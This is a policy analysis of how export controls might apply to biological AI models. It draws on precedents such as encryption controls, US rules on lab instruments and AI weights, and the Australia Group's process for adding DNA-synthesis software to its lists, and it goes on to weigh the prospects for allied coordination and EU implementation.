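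The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. After President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List in November 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. At the end of 1998, the Commerce Department dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most buyers after a one-time review.

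Foreign products played a large part in the campaign to relax US export controls on encryption. In June 1999 a survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies argued that the controls were losing them sales and achieving nothing, and a majority of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to loosen them. The companies had to win the argument politically because President Clinton had exempted encryption from the formal foreign availability review. Other pressures came from online shops and banks, which needed strong encryption, and from the courts. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on encryption source code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

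Some encryption development moved abroad. In early 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary and hired two local programmers who had written a free encryption library. The products weakened for export also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites fall back on export-grade encryption.

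The diplomatic record on encryption controls is mixed. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. Thirteen months later the United States abandoned most of its own limits.

The encryption controls probably had most effect on people who never thought about encryption. Foreign users of the standard browser got weak 40-bit encryption, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could download PGP, a free email encryption program that had been circulating abroad since 1991. The controls were still useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary traffic. The precedent is discouraging for biological models, because a control on them is meant to stop determined users, not the harmless ordinary ones.

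In other respects, biological models may be easier to control than encryption was. A competent programmer could implement a published encryption method in weeks, but could not reproduce a model trained on private laboratory data that quickly. Encryption also had a huge market that included banks and online shops, and these businesses seem unlikely to lobby for the right to export a model that could help start a pandemic.

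### Flow cytometers and mass spectrometers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already acted alone on biotechnology because of what AI might do with it. Its *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), effective 16 January 2025, moved two kinds of instrument into a new entry, ECCN 3A069. The first is advanced flow cytometers, which measure several properties of individual cells. The entry covers those that have at least 26 detectors or channels, or are specially designed to analyse the full spectrum of light. The second is a type of mass spectrometer designed to analyse whole proteins instead of fragments.

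BIS was worried that "countries of concern" could use the large, high-quality biological datasets these instruments can produce to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, links between brains and machines, synthetic materials inspired by biology and "possibly biological weapons". *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), published by the Washington think tank FDD, interprets the rule as an attempt to keep China from acquiring commercial biotechnology with military value.

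The licensing terms fit that reading. Exporters need no licence to ship the instruments to Country Group A:1, which includes most American allies, and can ship them to many other countries under a licence exception. Applications to export them to China face a presumption of denial. BIS also exempted instruments that American regulators have authorised as medical devices, so the control should not affect many hospitals.

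The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not announce matching controls by any ally, and no allied government appears to have adopted any since. Sony of Japan makes spectral flow cytometers, so a Chinese laboratory may have another supplier. Because BIS controlled the instruments partly for national-security reasons, an American manufacturer could use the formal foreign availability procedure if it had the evidence.

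BIS's estimate of the burden shows how little officials may know about costs when they act. The agency expected about 1,170 additional licences a year and estimated the extra work at around 580 hours, or half an hour each. This includes the time spent filling in the form but not the cost of cancelled sales, lost servicing contracts or laboratories switching to another supplier.

There seems to be no public evidence yet on whether the control has slowed Chinese research. It shows that BIS will control a biological item without allied agreement when it thinks the item will feed AI development, and that BIS can do so while sparing allies most of the inconvenience. It is a poor guide to how a control on models would perform, because each laboratory needs its own cytometer, while one smuggled copy of a model could supply every laboratory. But if data now limits progress in biological models, as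 Epoch AI suspects, controlling the instruments that generate the data may slow foreign developers in a way that is harder to reverse.

### Model weights and the best open model

The only US control list entry for AI weights, ECCN 4E091, had a threshold too high to cover biological models, but its design is instructive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded closed models trained with less computation than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open model anyone had published. Exporters could decide for themselves whether a model qualified, with help from official guidance, or ask BIS.

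Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would then rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, and the control would no longer cover closed models below the new threshold. This would be true wherever the open model came from, so a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a better open model.

This builds a kind of foreign availability test into the list entry, so exporters don't have to file claims and nobody has to negotiate a removal. A biological version could exempt any model no better than the best open one at the capability that concerned the government. That capability would be difficult to test for, and every public exemption would reveal that an open model with it existed. BIS might have to notify developers privately instead, which would make the rule less transparent and so remove some of the appeal of publishing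 it.

BIS also tried to limit the burden on allies. It let companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places receive controlled weights without a licence if they met security requirements, and it exempted those companies' foreign employees from the deemed-export requirement. The list included Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan, but left out Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU members. A Swiss drug company's laboratory in Munich would not have qualified, because its parent company was based in Switzerland. Switzerland is one of the leading producers of biological models, so using the same list in a biological control would antagonise a government whose help the United States needs. In January 2025 the European Commission publicly objected that the same rule gave EU members unequal access to chips.

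The entry never took effect in practice. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the original rule, including the control on weights, was still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded the original rule in November 2026, saying it had "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

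Most of the dispute over the framework was about chips and about ranking countries, so its withdrawal does not show that controls on weights fail. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* quotes the Commerce Department calling the whole framework "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", with no separate judgment of the controls on weights. The withdrawal does show that a new administration can abandon a control before anyone has to comply with it, which gives allies a reason to hesitate before copying one.

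BIS's reasoning about weights also applies poorly to biology. In 2025 it argued that foreigners who could not get the weights of the most advanced models would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own, and it was controlling those chips at the same time. Biological models need far fewer chips. The November 2026 rule restricts data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to an estimate reported by The Vanguard USA. If those chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete 10^24 operations, roughly the largest biological training run in Epoch AI's data, in under six weeks. A Chinese company could rent enough computing power for such a run without reaching the limit. Any lasting delay from a control on biological weights would have to come from data or expertise that foreign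 laboratories lacked.

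## How the Australia Group adds an item to its lists

An American licence requirement would delay access for longer if other producing countries adopted the same rule. Governments usually coordinate controls on items connected with biological weapons through the Australia Group. The group's list of biological equipment has one software entry, which covers programs that run DNA synthesisers. This entry is the closest precedent for a shared control on biological AI models. BIS issued the final American rule on this software eleven months after its public proposal.

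### From Iraq's chemical weapons to biology

The Australia Group grew out of a United Nations investigation into the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. The investigators traced chemicals, equipment and materials to suppliers in several Western states (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025). A buyer refused by one country could try another with looser rules. In 1985 Australia convened a meeting with 14 other countries and the European Commission to align export rules. Australia still chairs the Group and provides its small secretariat (Australian Foreign Minister, *40th anniversary of the Australia Group*, 2025).

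At first the Group dealt only with chemical weapons. It tightened its controls after a network of Western suppliers was found to have helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s. It began to cover biological weapons in the early 1990s, when evidence emerged that dual-use materials were reaching biological weapons programmes. Later it added controls on manufacturing equipment and related technology and software, as well as measures against terrorists.

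Most of these expansions followed a scandal or an attack. No scandal or attack has yet involved biological AI, which probably makes it harder to persuade 42 governments that the matter is urgent.

### Members, adherents and outsiders

The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, which rank next after the United States and China in Epoch AI's count of biological models, have belonged to the Group since the 1980s. Japan, South Korea and India also belong. India, the newest participant, joined in 2018. China, Russia, Israel and Singapore do not belong.

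Russia's absence has helped the Australia Group. Brockmann notes that the group is the only one of the four multilateral export-control regimes without Russia, and that the invasion of Ukraine has hampered the work of the other three.

To join the Australia Group, a country must be a party to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, must make, export or tranship listed items, and must run an effective licensing system. Every existing participant then has to agree.

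Since 2014, countries have had the easier option of notifying the chair that they will follow the Group's guidelines and lists. Nobody has to approve or check the declaration. Kazakhstan declared its adherence in 2015, and no other country did so until Albania on 20 May 2025. Montenegro followed later that year. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had not sent the formal notification by mid-2025. Brockmann suspects that some governments see adherence as second-class membership with few clear benefits.

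None of the three adherents is a prominent developer of biological models, so their declarations hardly affect the supply of these models. Many other countries copy the Group's lists without declaring adherence, often by adopting the EU's dual-use list, which incorporates them. An item the Group adds can therefore appear on control lists well beyond the countries that agreed to it, though a government that copies a list may not enforce it.

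### What the members promise

The WTO's *Australia Group*, prepared by the Group's secretariat, describes the Group as an informal arrangement that places no legally binding obligations on participants. A government that ignored a listing would break a political promise to its partners. Exporters face legal penalties only because each government writes the entries into its own law.

The Australia Group has five common control lists, which cover the chemicals used to make chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists also cover related technology and software.

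Participants license exports of these items under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). A government should refuse a transfer if it judges that the buyer wants the item for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Each government makes this judgment on its own. It can speed up licensing for destinations with excellent records, which keeps trade among participants easy.

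The guidelines include a "no undercut" rule. If Britain refuses to let a company sell a listed fermenter to a laboratory, and the laboratory then orders a similar one from a German company, Germany should consult Britain before it grants a licence. Germany may still approve the sale after the consultation. The rule applies only when the customer is the same and Britain's refusal still stands.

This rule would be hard to apply to AI models. It defines an "essentially identical" export in terms of biological agents, chemicals and equipment, and leaves out software. Participants would have to decide when a British genome model and a German one were similar enough to trigger a consultation. The rule would also be useless against anonymous downloads, because it depends on knowing who the customer is.

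Members also need "catch-all" powers, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects a link to chemical or biological weapons. A member could already use these powers to stop a company from sending an AI model to a known weapons programme, but catch-all refusals are exempt from the no-undercut rule. If the model were listed and one member refused a sale, other members would have to consult that member before supplying the same customer. Listing would also extend the licence requirement to sales that had raised no suspicion.

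### The path of a proposal

The Group holds a plenary every year, usually in Paris, and normally one intersessional meeting hosted by another member. Recent intersessionals took place in Rome, Berlin, Bucharest and Prague. A new entry generally goes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A participating government, or one of the Group's expert bodies, puts forward a text.
2. **Technical study.** National experts compare notes on the technology, mainly in a standing body called the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting.
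3. **Agreement.** Licensing and policy officials discuss the text in the Implementation Meeting, which decides by consensus. Its decisions on the lists usually need no further approval from the plenary.
4. **Silence procedure.** If the officials have accepted the text only provisionally, it goes back to their governments with a deadline. The Group adopts it unless a participant objects in time.
5. **National law.** The Group publishes the new list, and each participant changes its own regulations.

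Under the silence procedure, a proposed item is added unless a member objects. A government with mild reservations may decide that an objection, which its partners would notice, isn't worth the trouble. But any one of the 43 members, counting the EU, which has its own vote, can still block an entry.

The Australia Group publishes four factors that guide discussion of whether to add an item. The first two are whether anyone has used, made or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons, and whether it has significant potential for such use. The other two are whether a control could be expected to hinder weapons work, and whether governments and companies could apply the control at reasonable cost. The factors are neither exhaustive nor binding.

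Foreign availability is not named among the four, but it affects whether a control would hinder anybody. Brockmann lists it among the reasons members need careful consultation before they can agree on an emerging technology.

For biological models, with no publicly recorded attempt at misuse, the case would rest mainly on the second factor.

### DNA-synthesis software, 2018 to 2021

A nucleic acid synthesizer builds strands of DNA or RNA to order, and an assembler joins short strands into longer ones. BIS already controlled these machines under ECCN 2B352. The software entry covers programs designed for the controlled machines and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". BIS worried that such software could help someone produce pathogens and toxins without acquiring controlled genetic material.

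The process began on 19 November 2018, three months after Congress passed ECRA, when BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. BIS named biotechnology as one category and received 36 comments on it, but none specifically addressed controls on this software. BIS proposed the new entry, ECCN 2D352, on 6 November 2020.

In the Federal Register notice of that proposal, BIS warned that the control would be unilateral unless the Australia Group adopted a comparable one. BIS allowed 45 days for comments and asked whether the control should be multilateral. It also asked about foreign development and the other matters that section 1758 requires officials to consider.

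Only four respondents commented. Two of them wanted a multilateral control, one for the sake of American industry and the other out of concern about biological weapons. The other comments and BIS's answers, published in the Federal Register notice of the final rule, also matter for AI models.

One respondent argued that section 1758 covers only "technology" in the narrow sense of technical information, not software. BIS replied that "technologies" in that section includes goods and software. On that reading, BIS could apply section 1758 to a biological model whether it classed the weights as software or as technology.

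Another respondent objected to the words "capable of" because an exporter might not know that a product could do something its makers had never intended. BIS answered that a control limited to software designed specifically for making pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". The objection would be stronger for a biological model, whose developer may not know what it can do.

The Group considered the software at a virtual Implementation Meeting in May 2021 and later adopted the entry through the silence procedure. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg dates the adoption to August. BIS's final rule took effect on 5 October.

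| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| BIS asks about emerging biotechnology in general | 19 November 2018 | |
| BIS proposes ECCN 2D352 | 6 November 2020 | Almost 24 months |
| Implementation Meeting decides to add the software | May 2021 | 6 months |
| Group adopts the entry by silence procedure | August 2021 | 3 months |
| US rule takes effect | 5 October 2021 | About 2 months |

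The eleven months from proposal to final rule were quick for an international agreement. Most of the work had come earlier, in the two years BIS spent narrowing "biotechnology" to one kind of software. The United States has arguably begun to do the same for AI models, since researchers have already proposed which capabilities to look for, but BIS has not published any text.

BIS left the software off its control list while it waited for the Group. That was probably a small risk in 2021, but it could be a larger one with a new AI model. Open reproductions of AlphaFold 3 appeared within about a year of its announcement, so a shared control that took eleven months might arrive just as the capability became public. BIS could control the model in the meantime with a one-year 0Y521 entry, which would have been long enough in the DNA-synthesis case.

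The finished control was light. It requires a licence for most countries, including China, Singapore and Israel, according to Fenwick's *New Controls on Biotech Software May Restrict Exports, Trigger CFIUS Filings*. Exporters don't need one for most NATO members, the EU countries and several other participants in the Group, such as Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. BIS expected the control to add about 15 licence applications a year, with the extra paperwork taking 7 hours and 39 minutes in total and costing $230. These estimates exclude any lost sales or delayed research.

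BIS expected some of the licence applications to concern people inside the United States, because many American university and military laboratories used the software and related technology, and foreign students, faculty and employees would need deemed-export licences to receive the technology. Controls on biological models would also lead to applications for people inside the country.

### Peptide synthesizers and marine toxins

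Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and laboratories use automated machines to make them for drugs and research. BIS asked for comments on controlling these machines in 2022, and several American companies said they were worried about the effect. It proposed a control in April 2023 and issued the final rule on 23 December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). The final rule came 20 months after the proposal, nearly twice as long as for the DNA-synthesis software.

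BIS accounted for some of that time. Its December 2024 rule implemented decisions the Group made at its meetings in 2023 and 2024, the last of which ended in early June 2024, so BIS took at least six months to issue the rule. If biological models followed this slower timetable, a temporary 0Y521 entry would expire before the permanent one was ready, and BIS would have to extend it.

The process was faster for four toxins that occur naturally in marine life. BIS proposed controlling them under section 1758 in May 2022. The Group had agreed to list them by January 2023, when BIS published its final rule.

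### Why these items passed

The Australia Group does not publish its deliberations, so any explanation of why it agreed to add these items is partly guesswork. Still, the software, the peptide synthesizers and the toxins have a good deal in common.

These items were all easy to recognise. A toxin has a known chemical identity. The peptide entry covers machines that can make at least one millimole, so a manufacturer can check its own specifications. The software entry covers only programs designed for a listed synthesizer or assembler, so its precision comes from the definitions of those machines.

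These items were also similar to ones the Group already controlled, so members did not need to be persuaded to add them. The Group already had a list of toxins, and the software was for a machine whose export already needed a licence. The commercial stakes were low, at least for the DNA-synthesis software, and members could continue trading with one another much as before.

In each case, BIS published its intentions before the United States acted, so other governments could see a text and the reasoning behind it. They may also have concluded that the United States was likely to go ahead anyway, though nothing public confirms that this influenced them.

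A narrow control on biological models could match the controls on these items in its low commercial cost and its link to weapons. But the controlled models would be harder to recognise, since a specification sheet does not show a model's dangerous abilities. Brockmann notes that a control is hard to write while the technical features that might define an item are changing quickly. In such cases, he writes, many states prefer to talk to the companies and laboratories concerned and rely on catch-all powers.

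### Proposals that failed

The United States had three proposals accepted in four years, but the public record does not show how often the Group rejects US proposals. The Group's work on the lists is strictly confidential, and the chair's public statements report only what participants agreed. No defeated or stalled proposal on biotechnology has been made public, though there may have been several.

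Some American controls have no known counterpart on the Group's lists, including a single paragraph of BIS's main toxin entry and the controls BIS placed on flow cytometers and mass spectrometers in January 2025. These gaps are weak evidence of failure, because BIS may never have asked the Group to adopt the controls, or the Group may still be discussing them.

Outside observers often complain that the export control regimes are slow to deal with emerging technology. The usual explanations are that the regimes meet at most twice a year, need consensus and lack attention from senior politicians. Brockmann partly agrees but adds that the Australia Group has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than any other regime. If any existing regime could list a biological model, it is probably the Australia Group.

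### What the current lists cover

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software*, dated 1 October 2025, contains no entry for AI models. Its only software entry dates from 2021, and the wording has not changed since.

That entry nevertheless covers more than it used to. In the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022), the machines had to be designed to make nucleic acids more than 1.5 kilobases (1,500 letters of genetic code) long, with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 the Group had cut the length to 0.5 kilobases and dropped the error condition. It made these changes in the hardware entry and left the software text unchanged, but because more machines now qualify, the software entry also covers software designed for them.

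The entry does not cover an ordinary protein or genome model, because its developers did not design it for a synthesizer. It might cover a program that came with a listed synthesizer and used a model to design sequences, but it would still not cover the many models that researchers run on general-purpose computers.

It is also doubtful whether model weights count as software under the Group's definitions. The Group defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, but weights are numbers that a program uses. They might count as technology, but the biological equipment list controls technology only if it is directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment.

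The most important limit is an exemption for anything "in the public domain", which resembles the American exclusion for "published" material. Copyright does not take an item out of the public domain for this purpose. If the Group listed a biological model under its standard terms, the exemption would apparently cover weights posted online. Weights that a developer sends only to approved applicants who promise not to share them would probably still be controlled.

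The Group could make an exception for models and control them even when they are published, but that would mean asking 42 countries to restrict the publication of research, a much bigger request than adding a machine to the list. Without that exception, a shared control would mainly bind companies that wanted to keep their weights private anyway, and would do little about the academic laboratories that publish most of the models.

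### AI in the chair's statements

After the July 2025 plenary in Sydney, the chair reported that participants had discussed emerging technology, including AI, and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group (2025)). Participants also agreed to add new items to the lists, but the chair announced no control on AI models.

The Group met again in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026, and the chair repeated the previous year's sentence about AI word for word (Australia Group (2026)). Participants updated the lists again, so the October 2025 text may no longer be the latest. The chair again mentioned no control on AI models.

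The repetition is weak evidence that the discussion has stalled, because the chair reuses large parts of the statement every year, as Brockmann points out, and the experts may have made progress that the statement leaves out. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) put slightly more emphasis on the danger, writing that the chair had reported discussions of the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI.

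Some discussion of AI's benefits may be about its use in licensing offices. Brockmann and Héau (2025), in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, suggest that officials could share their experience of using AI in their work through the Group. In South Korea, for instance, an AI system makes a first attempt at classifying nuclear items for export. A government can support such tools without having a view on whether to control a genome model.

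The Group can next discuss a control at the intersessional meeting in Bratislava and the Paris plenary in mid-2027. If BIS published a proposal in January 2027 and the process moved as quickly as it did for the DNA-synthesis software, the Group would adopt the entry in October and the American rule would follow in December. Other members would apply the entry once they had changed their own laws.

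## Prospects for a shared control among allies

No government has published a draft Australia Group entry for biological AI models. To adopt one, 42 governments and the EU would have to agree on which models to control, whether the control should cover weights that a developer wants to publish, and whether it justifies the burden on their own laboratories. A smaller set of allies could act without the rest, as several did for quantum computers in 2024, but they would also need a workable text.

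### What an entry might look like

The Group's list of biological equipment ends at item 11, peptide synthesizers. A twelfth item could read something like this (the wording is invented, and a real entry would have to name the capabilities):

The proposed item 12, "Biological AI models," would cover the weights of a model trained mainly on protein or nucleic acid data if its training used 10^23 operations or more and it has a listed capability at or above the level given in the technical note. The item would not cover a model that is no better at the listed capability than a model in the public domain.

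Because of condition (a), small developers don't have to check condition (b). Its compute threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Training a model of this kind typically takes about six operations per weight for each unit of data, such as one amino acid. A laboratory in Lyon that trained a model with three billion weights on a trillion amino acids would have used about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold, and could export the model without testing it. The largest biological training runs, at about 10^24 operations, would be well over the threshold.

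A computing threshold is a crude filter, though. If progress now depends more on data than on computing power, a fairly small model could have the capability that the entry is meant to control and still fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover more such models, but more university groups would then have to pay for tests.

### Software or technology

The entry would also have to classify weights as software or technology. Brockmann and Héau explain that governments usually control software either for a specific technical capability or because its makers designed it for another controlled item. A capability-based entry for models would follow the first pattern. But weights fit the Australia Group's definition of software poorly, and they might count as technology. The Group gives "models" as an example of technical data, a form of technology, listing them between diagrams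 and formulae. The drafters presumably meant engineering models, but a government that wanted to class weights as technology could point to the word.

Whether model weights count as technology or software matters most to universities. The Group exempts "basic scientific research" from its technology controls but has no such exemption for software. A university in Heidelberg could therefore argue that the unreleased weights of a model it built to study evolution needed no licence, but only if weights were technology. The technology controls also apply only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so a government reluctant to control weights could cite its own law as a reason not to.

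Software therefore looks like the better choice for an effective control, but it would be awkward for the United States, because the US rule on deemed exports does not cover ready-to-run software. Most allies have no general equivalent of that rule, so they would not have this difficulty. The Group could avoid the problem by defining "weights" separately and choosing exemptions to suit them. It already writes special definitions when needed, such as the one for "system synthesis scale" in the peptide entry.

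### Who would test the models

The control-list entries for quantum computers that allies adopted in 2024 start at 34 working qubits, the basic units of such a machine, provided the error rate is low enough. A manufacturer can therefore tell from the qubit count and error rate whether it needs a licence, whereas condition (b) would require somebody to test the biological AI model.

The United Kingdom is probably the ally best equipped to test biological AI models for misuse risk, because its AI Security Institute already evaluates how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. But Smith, Rose and colleagues advised the government in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* that evaluations were not yet a practical way to assess specialised biological tools. They recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature with outside experts. Such reviews can identify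 which kinds of model are a concern, but exporters can't use them to determine whether a particular file needs a licence.

Many of the other participants have no comparable institute. Brockmann and Héau report that in most countries the staff and budgets of export control authorities have not kept up with their workload, so applications take longer and exporters get less help with classification. A licensing officer in Cyprus or Iceland could not be expected to judge a genome model without help.

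One participant could test models for the others. The Group already divides some work this way. According to Brockmann, the United States maintains the unofficial handbook to the Group's control lists. But a Swiss company might not want to give a foreign government its model weights, which are its most valuable file, and sending them abroad for testing would be an export. The tester would probably have to visit the developer or run the tests through an API.

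### The exemption for material in the public domain

Even if every participant adopted the entry, the Group's public-domain exemption would still let open-weight models circulate freely. If a university in Bayreuth posted the weights of a listed model for anyone to copy, a company in Hamburg could send the file to Karachi without asking the German government.

It is less clear whether the university would need a licence to post the weights. The weights are not in the public domain until they are uploaded, and EU law treats making controlled software available online to people outside the EU as an export. The Dutch government applied similar reasoning in 2012, when it told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send a paper on bird flu to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the licence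 had been necessary, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed one.

A government that followed the Dutch reading could require a licence for the first upload without any change to the Group's exemption. But it would have to learn of the model before publication, and an international team could publish from a country with a more relaxed reading.

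Removing the exemption altogether would be much harder. The participants would have to agree to a note saying that it does not cover listed weights, and then defend that note at home:

- In the United Kingdom, section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication and making information public. Ministers may restrict these only as far as necessary.
- Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom.
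- The United States would have to write an exception to its own exclusion for published material and defend it against free-speech claims.

Encryption is a discouraging precedent for a shared control. When the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tightened their encryption controls in 1998, they withdrew the exemption for software sold in shops but kept the one for software in the public domain. Free encryption programs therefore stayed outside the control, even though the United States had pressed hard for tighter rules.

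Members might accept a narrower rule, such as requiring a licence for the first publication of weights that a government has already tested and found to have a listed capability. This would probably affect very few models and not interfere with ordinary research. It would not restrict copies already online, but without at least this requirement, the control would give some laboratories a reason to publish the models that governments wanted them to withhold.

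### What the main producers have at stake

The governments of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and Australia do not appear to have publicly called for export controls on biological AI models or ruled them out. Their likely positions have to be inferred from what they have said about AI, research and trade, and from which of their laboratories would need licences.

Britain may have the most to lose commercially, because the burden would fall on developers of closed models and it is home to Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and InstaDeep. A listing would also end any advantage these companies gained from a control that bound only their American rivals. Britain also takes the risks more seriously than most. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as less cautious than the EU but more willing to address AI risks than the United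 States. The paper proposes defensive measures against the risks from biological design tools, and notes that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most powerful AI but had not yet done so.

British advice on biological models has tended to favour voluntary measures. Smith and colleagues wanted the government to write guidelines for developers and seek commitments to follow them, because the risks were not yet understood well enough to design suitable regulation. Anyone who accepts that reasoning will want better evidence before agreeing to add models to an export control list. The best reply is that listing a few tested models requires much less evidence than passing a law that covers the whole field.

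In Germany, universities led the work on ProtBERT and ProtGPT2, both widely used open models, so the public-domain exemption would cover much of the country's best-known work. German researchers would have little reason to oppose a listing unless it removed that exemption. France is probably in a similar position. It co-hosts most of the Group's plenaries, and at its AI summit in February 2025 dozens of governments, including all those discussed here except Britain, endorsed a declaration that named openness among the aims of AI policy. The declaration was too general to commit any of them to a position on the weights of biological models. France and Germany have also adopted national controls on other emerging technologies, so neither objects to such controls in principle.

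Switzerland has large drug companies that buy and build closed models, and its public universities released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025. Switzerland would want trade with allies to stay easy. The January 2025 American rule left it off the list of trusted countries for AI weights, and Swiss officials would reasonably want an assurance that it would not be left off again.

Canada and Japan seem to have less at stake as suppliers. Canada may care more about easy access to American technology, since the United States exempts it from many licence requirements. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update to the Australia Group's Common Control List* explains a change in the Group's equipment list to laboratory staff, and a new entry for models would need a similar explanation. Japan has put its effort into persuading its neighbours to adopt controls. At the June 2026 plenary it presented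 its talks with Asian governments and its work in the Philippines, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026). Adding models to the Group's lists would give that outreach wider effect, because countries that copy the lists would eventually copy the new entry.

Allies will also look at what the United States does at home. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A British official could fairly ask why Britain should restrict models that the United States lets its own scientists build.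 American diplomats could answer that export controls, like the policy's exception, deal with foreign access. That answer would be convincing for a licence requirement on private weights, but much less so for a limit on publication.

### Should Australia lead?

The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) argues that Australia should do for AI what it did for chemical weapons in 1985. It says that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier for terrorists and lone actors to develop, that open-weight models are particularly vulnerable to misuse, and that governments should not wait for a catastrophe. It therefore calls for the Australia Group to give its work on AI a higher priority.

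This argument has some merit. Australia already runs the Group, and its foreign minister has called the Group's founding part of her party's "proud legacy". It also has fewer leading biological models to protect than Britain or Switzerland, so other governments are less likely to suspect it of seeking a commercial advantage.

One objection is that Australia has done little at home. The article concedes this and devotes most of its recommendations to domestic measures, such as mandatory rules for high-risk and general-purpose AI and a system for reporting incidents. It does not propose an export control on models. The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead of new mandatory rules. Heavily redacted meeting notes released by the Australian Department of Home Affairs describe an institute that would monitor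 and test AI and share its findings with other agencies.

Officials in those meetings were cautious about regulating biotechnology. They wanted to "protect and promote" the industry, noted how much revenue it brings in, and thought current rules offered some protection for now. Australia's foreign ministry asked colleagues to get in touch if they wanted to achieve particular effects internationally. The redactions may hide firmer views, but the visible text does not suggest that officials were preparing a diplomatic campaign.

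Australia's permanent role as chair may also make leadership harder. Brockmann warns that other participants could become complacent and leave the agenda to the chair, and Australia already bears most of the cost of running the Group. A proposal from Britain or Germany, with Australia as a neutral mediator, might have a better chance because the proposing country's own companies would need licences.

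A modest first step for Australia would be adding biological models to a short section of the Australia Group's equipment list. That section names items, such as small agricultural spraying drones, that the Group's experts want governments to mention when they advise industry. The addition would require no licences and no exact threshold. It would give national officials a reason to talk to developers, but developers could still export the weights.

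### How a listing would become law

Annex I of Regulation 2021/821 is the list of dual-use items that applies in all 27 EU countries. The European Commission amends it by delegated regulation, using powers that Regulation 2021/821 gives it. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission's delegated Regulation updating Annex I* explains that the Commission usually does this at least once a year to reflect decisions of the export-control regimes. The Council and the European Parliament then have two months to object.

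The Group's decisions can take a long time to enter EU law. The Group had agreed to control peptide synthesizers by June 2024, but the EU added them only in the update it published in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. The delay was at least 17 months. If the Group adopted an entry for models in October 2027, the same delay would bring it into EU law in March 2029, when the models that prompted it might well be obsolete.

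Once an item is in Annex I, exporters need authorisation to send it outside the EU. Most listed items move freely between member states, and a general authorisation covers most exports to close partners, including the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and Australia. If that authorisation covered the new entry, a laboratory in Munich could share unreleased weights with colleagues in Boston without applying for an individual licence.

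Article 9 lets a member state require a licence for an item the EU has not listed, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The state must notify the Commission, which publishes the national lists. Under Article 10, other member states can then require a licence for similar exports case by case. Suppose Germany listed a type of model and a French company wanted to sell a similar one to a suspicious customer. The German control would not automatically apply in France. The company would need a licence only if the French authorities informed it that the sale raised a security concern.

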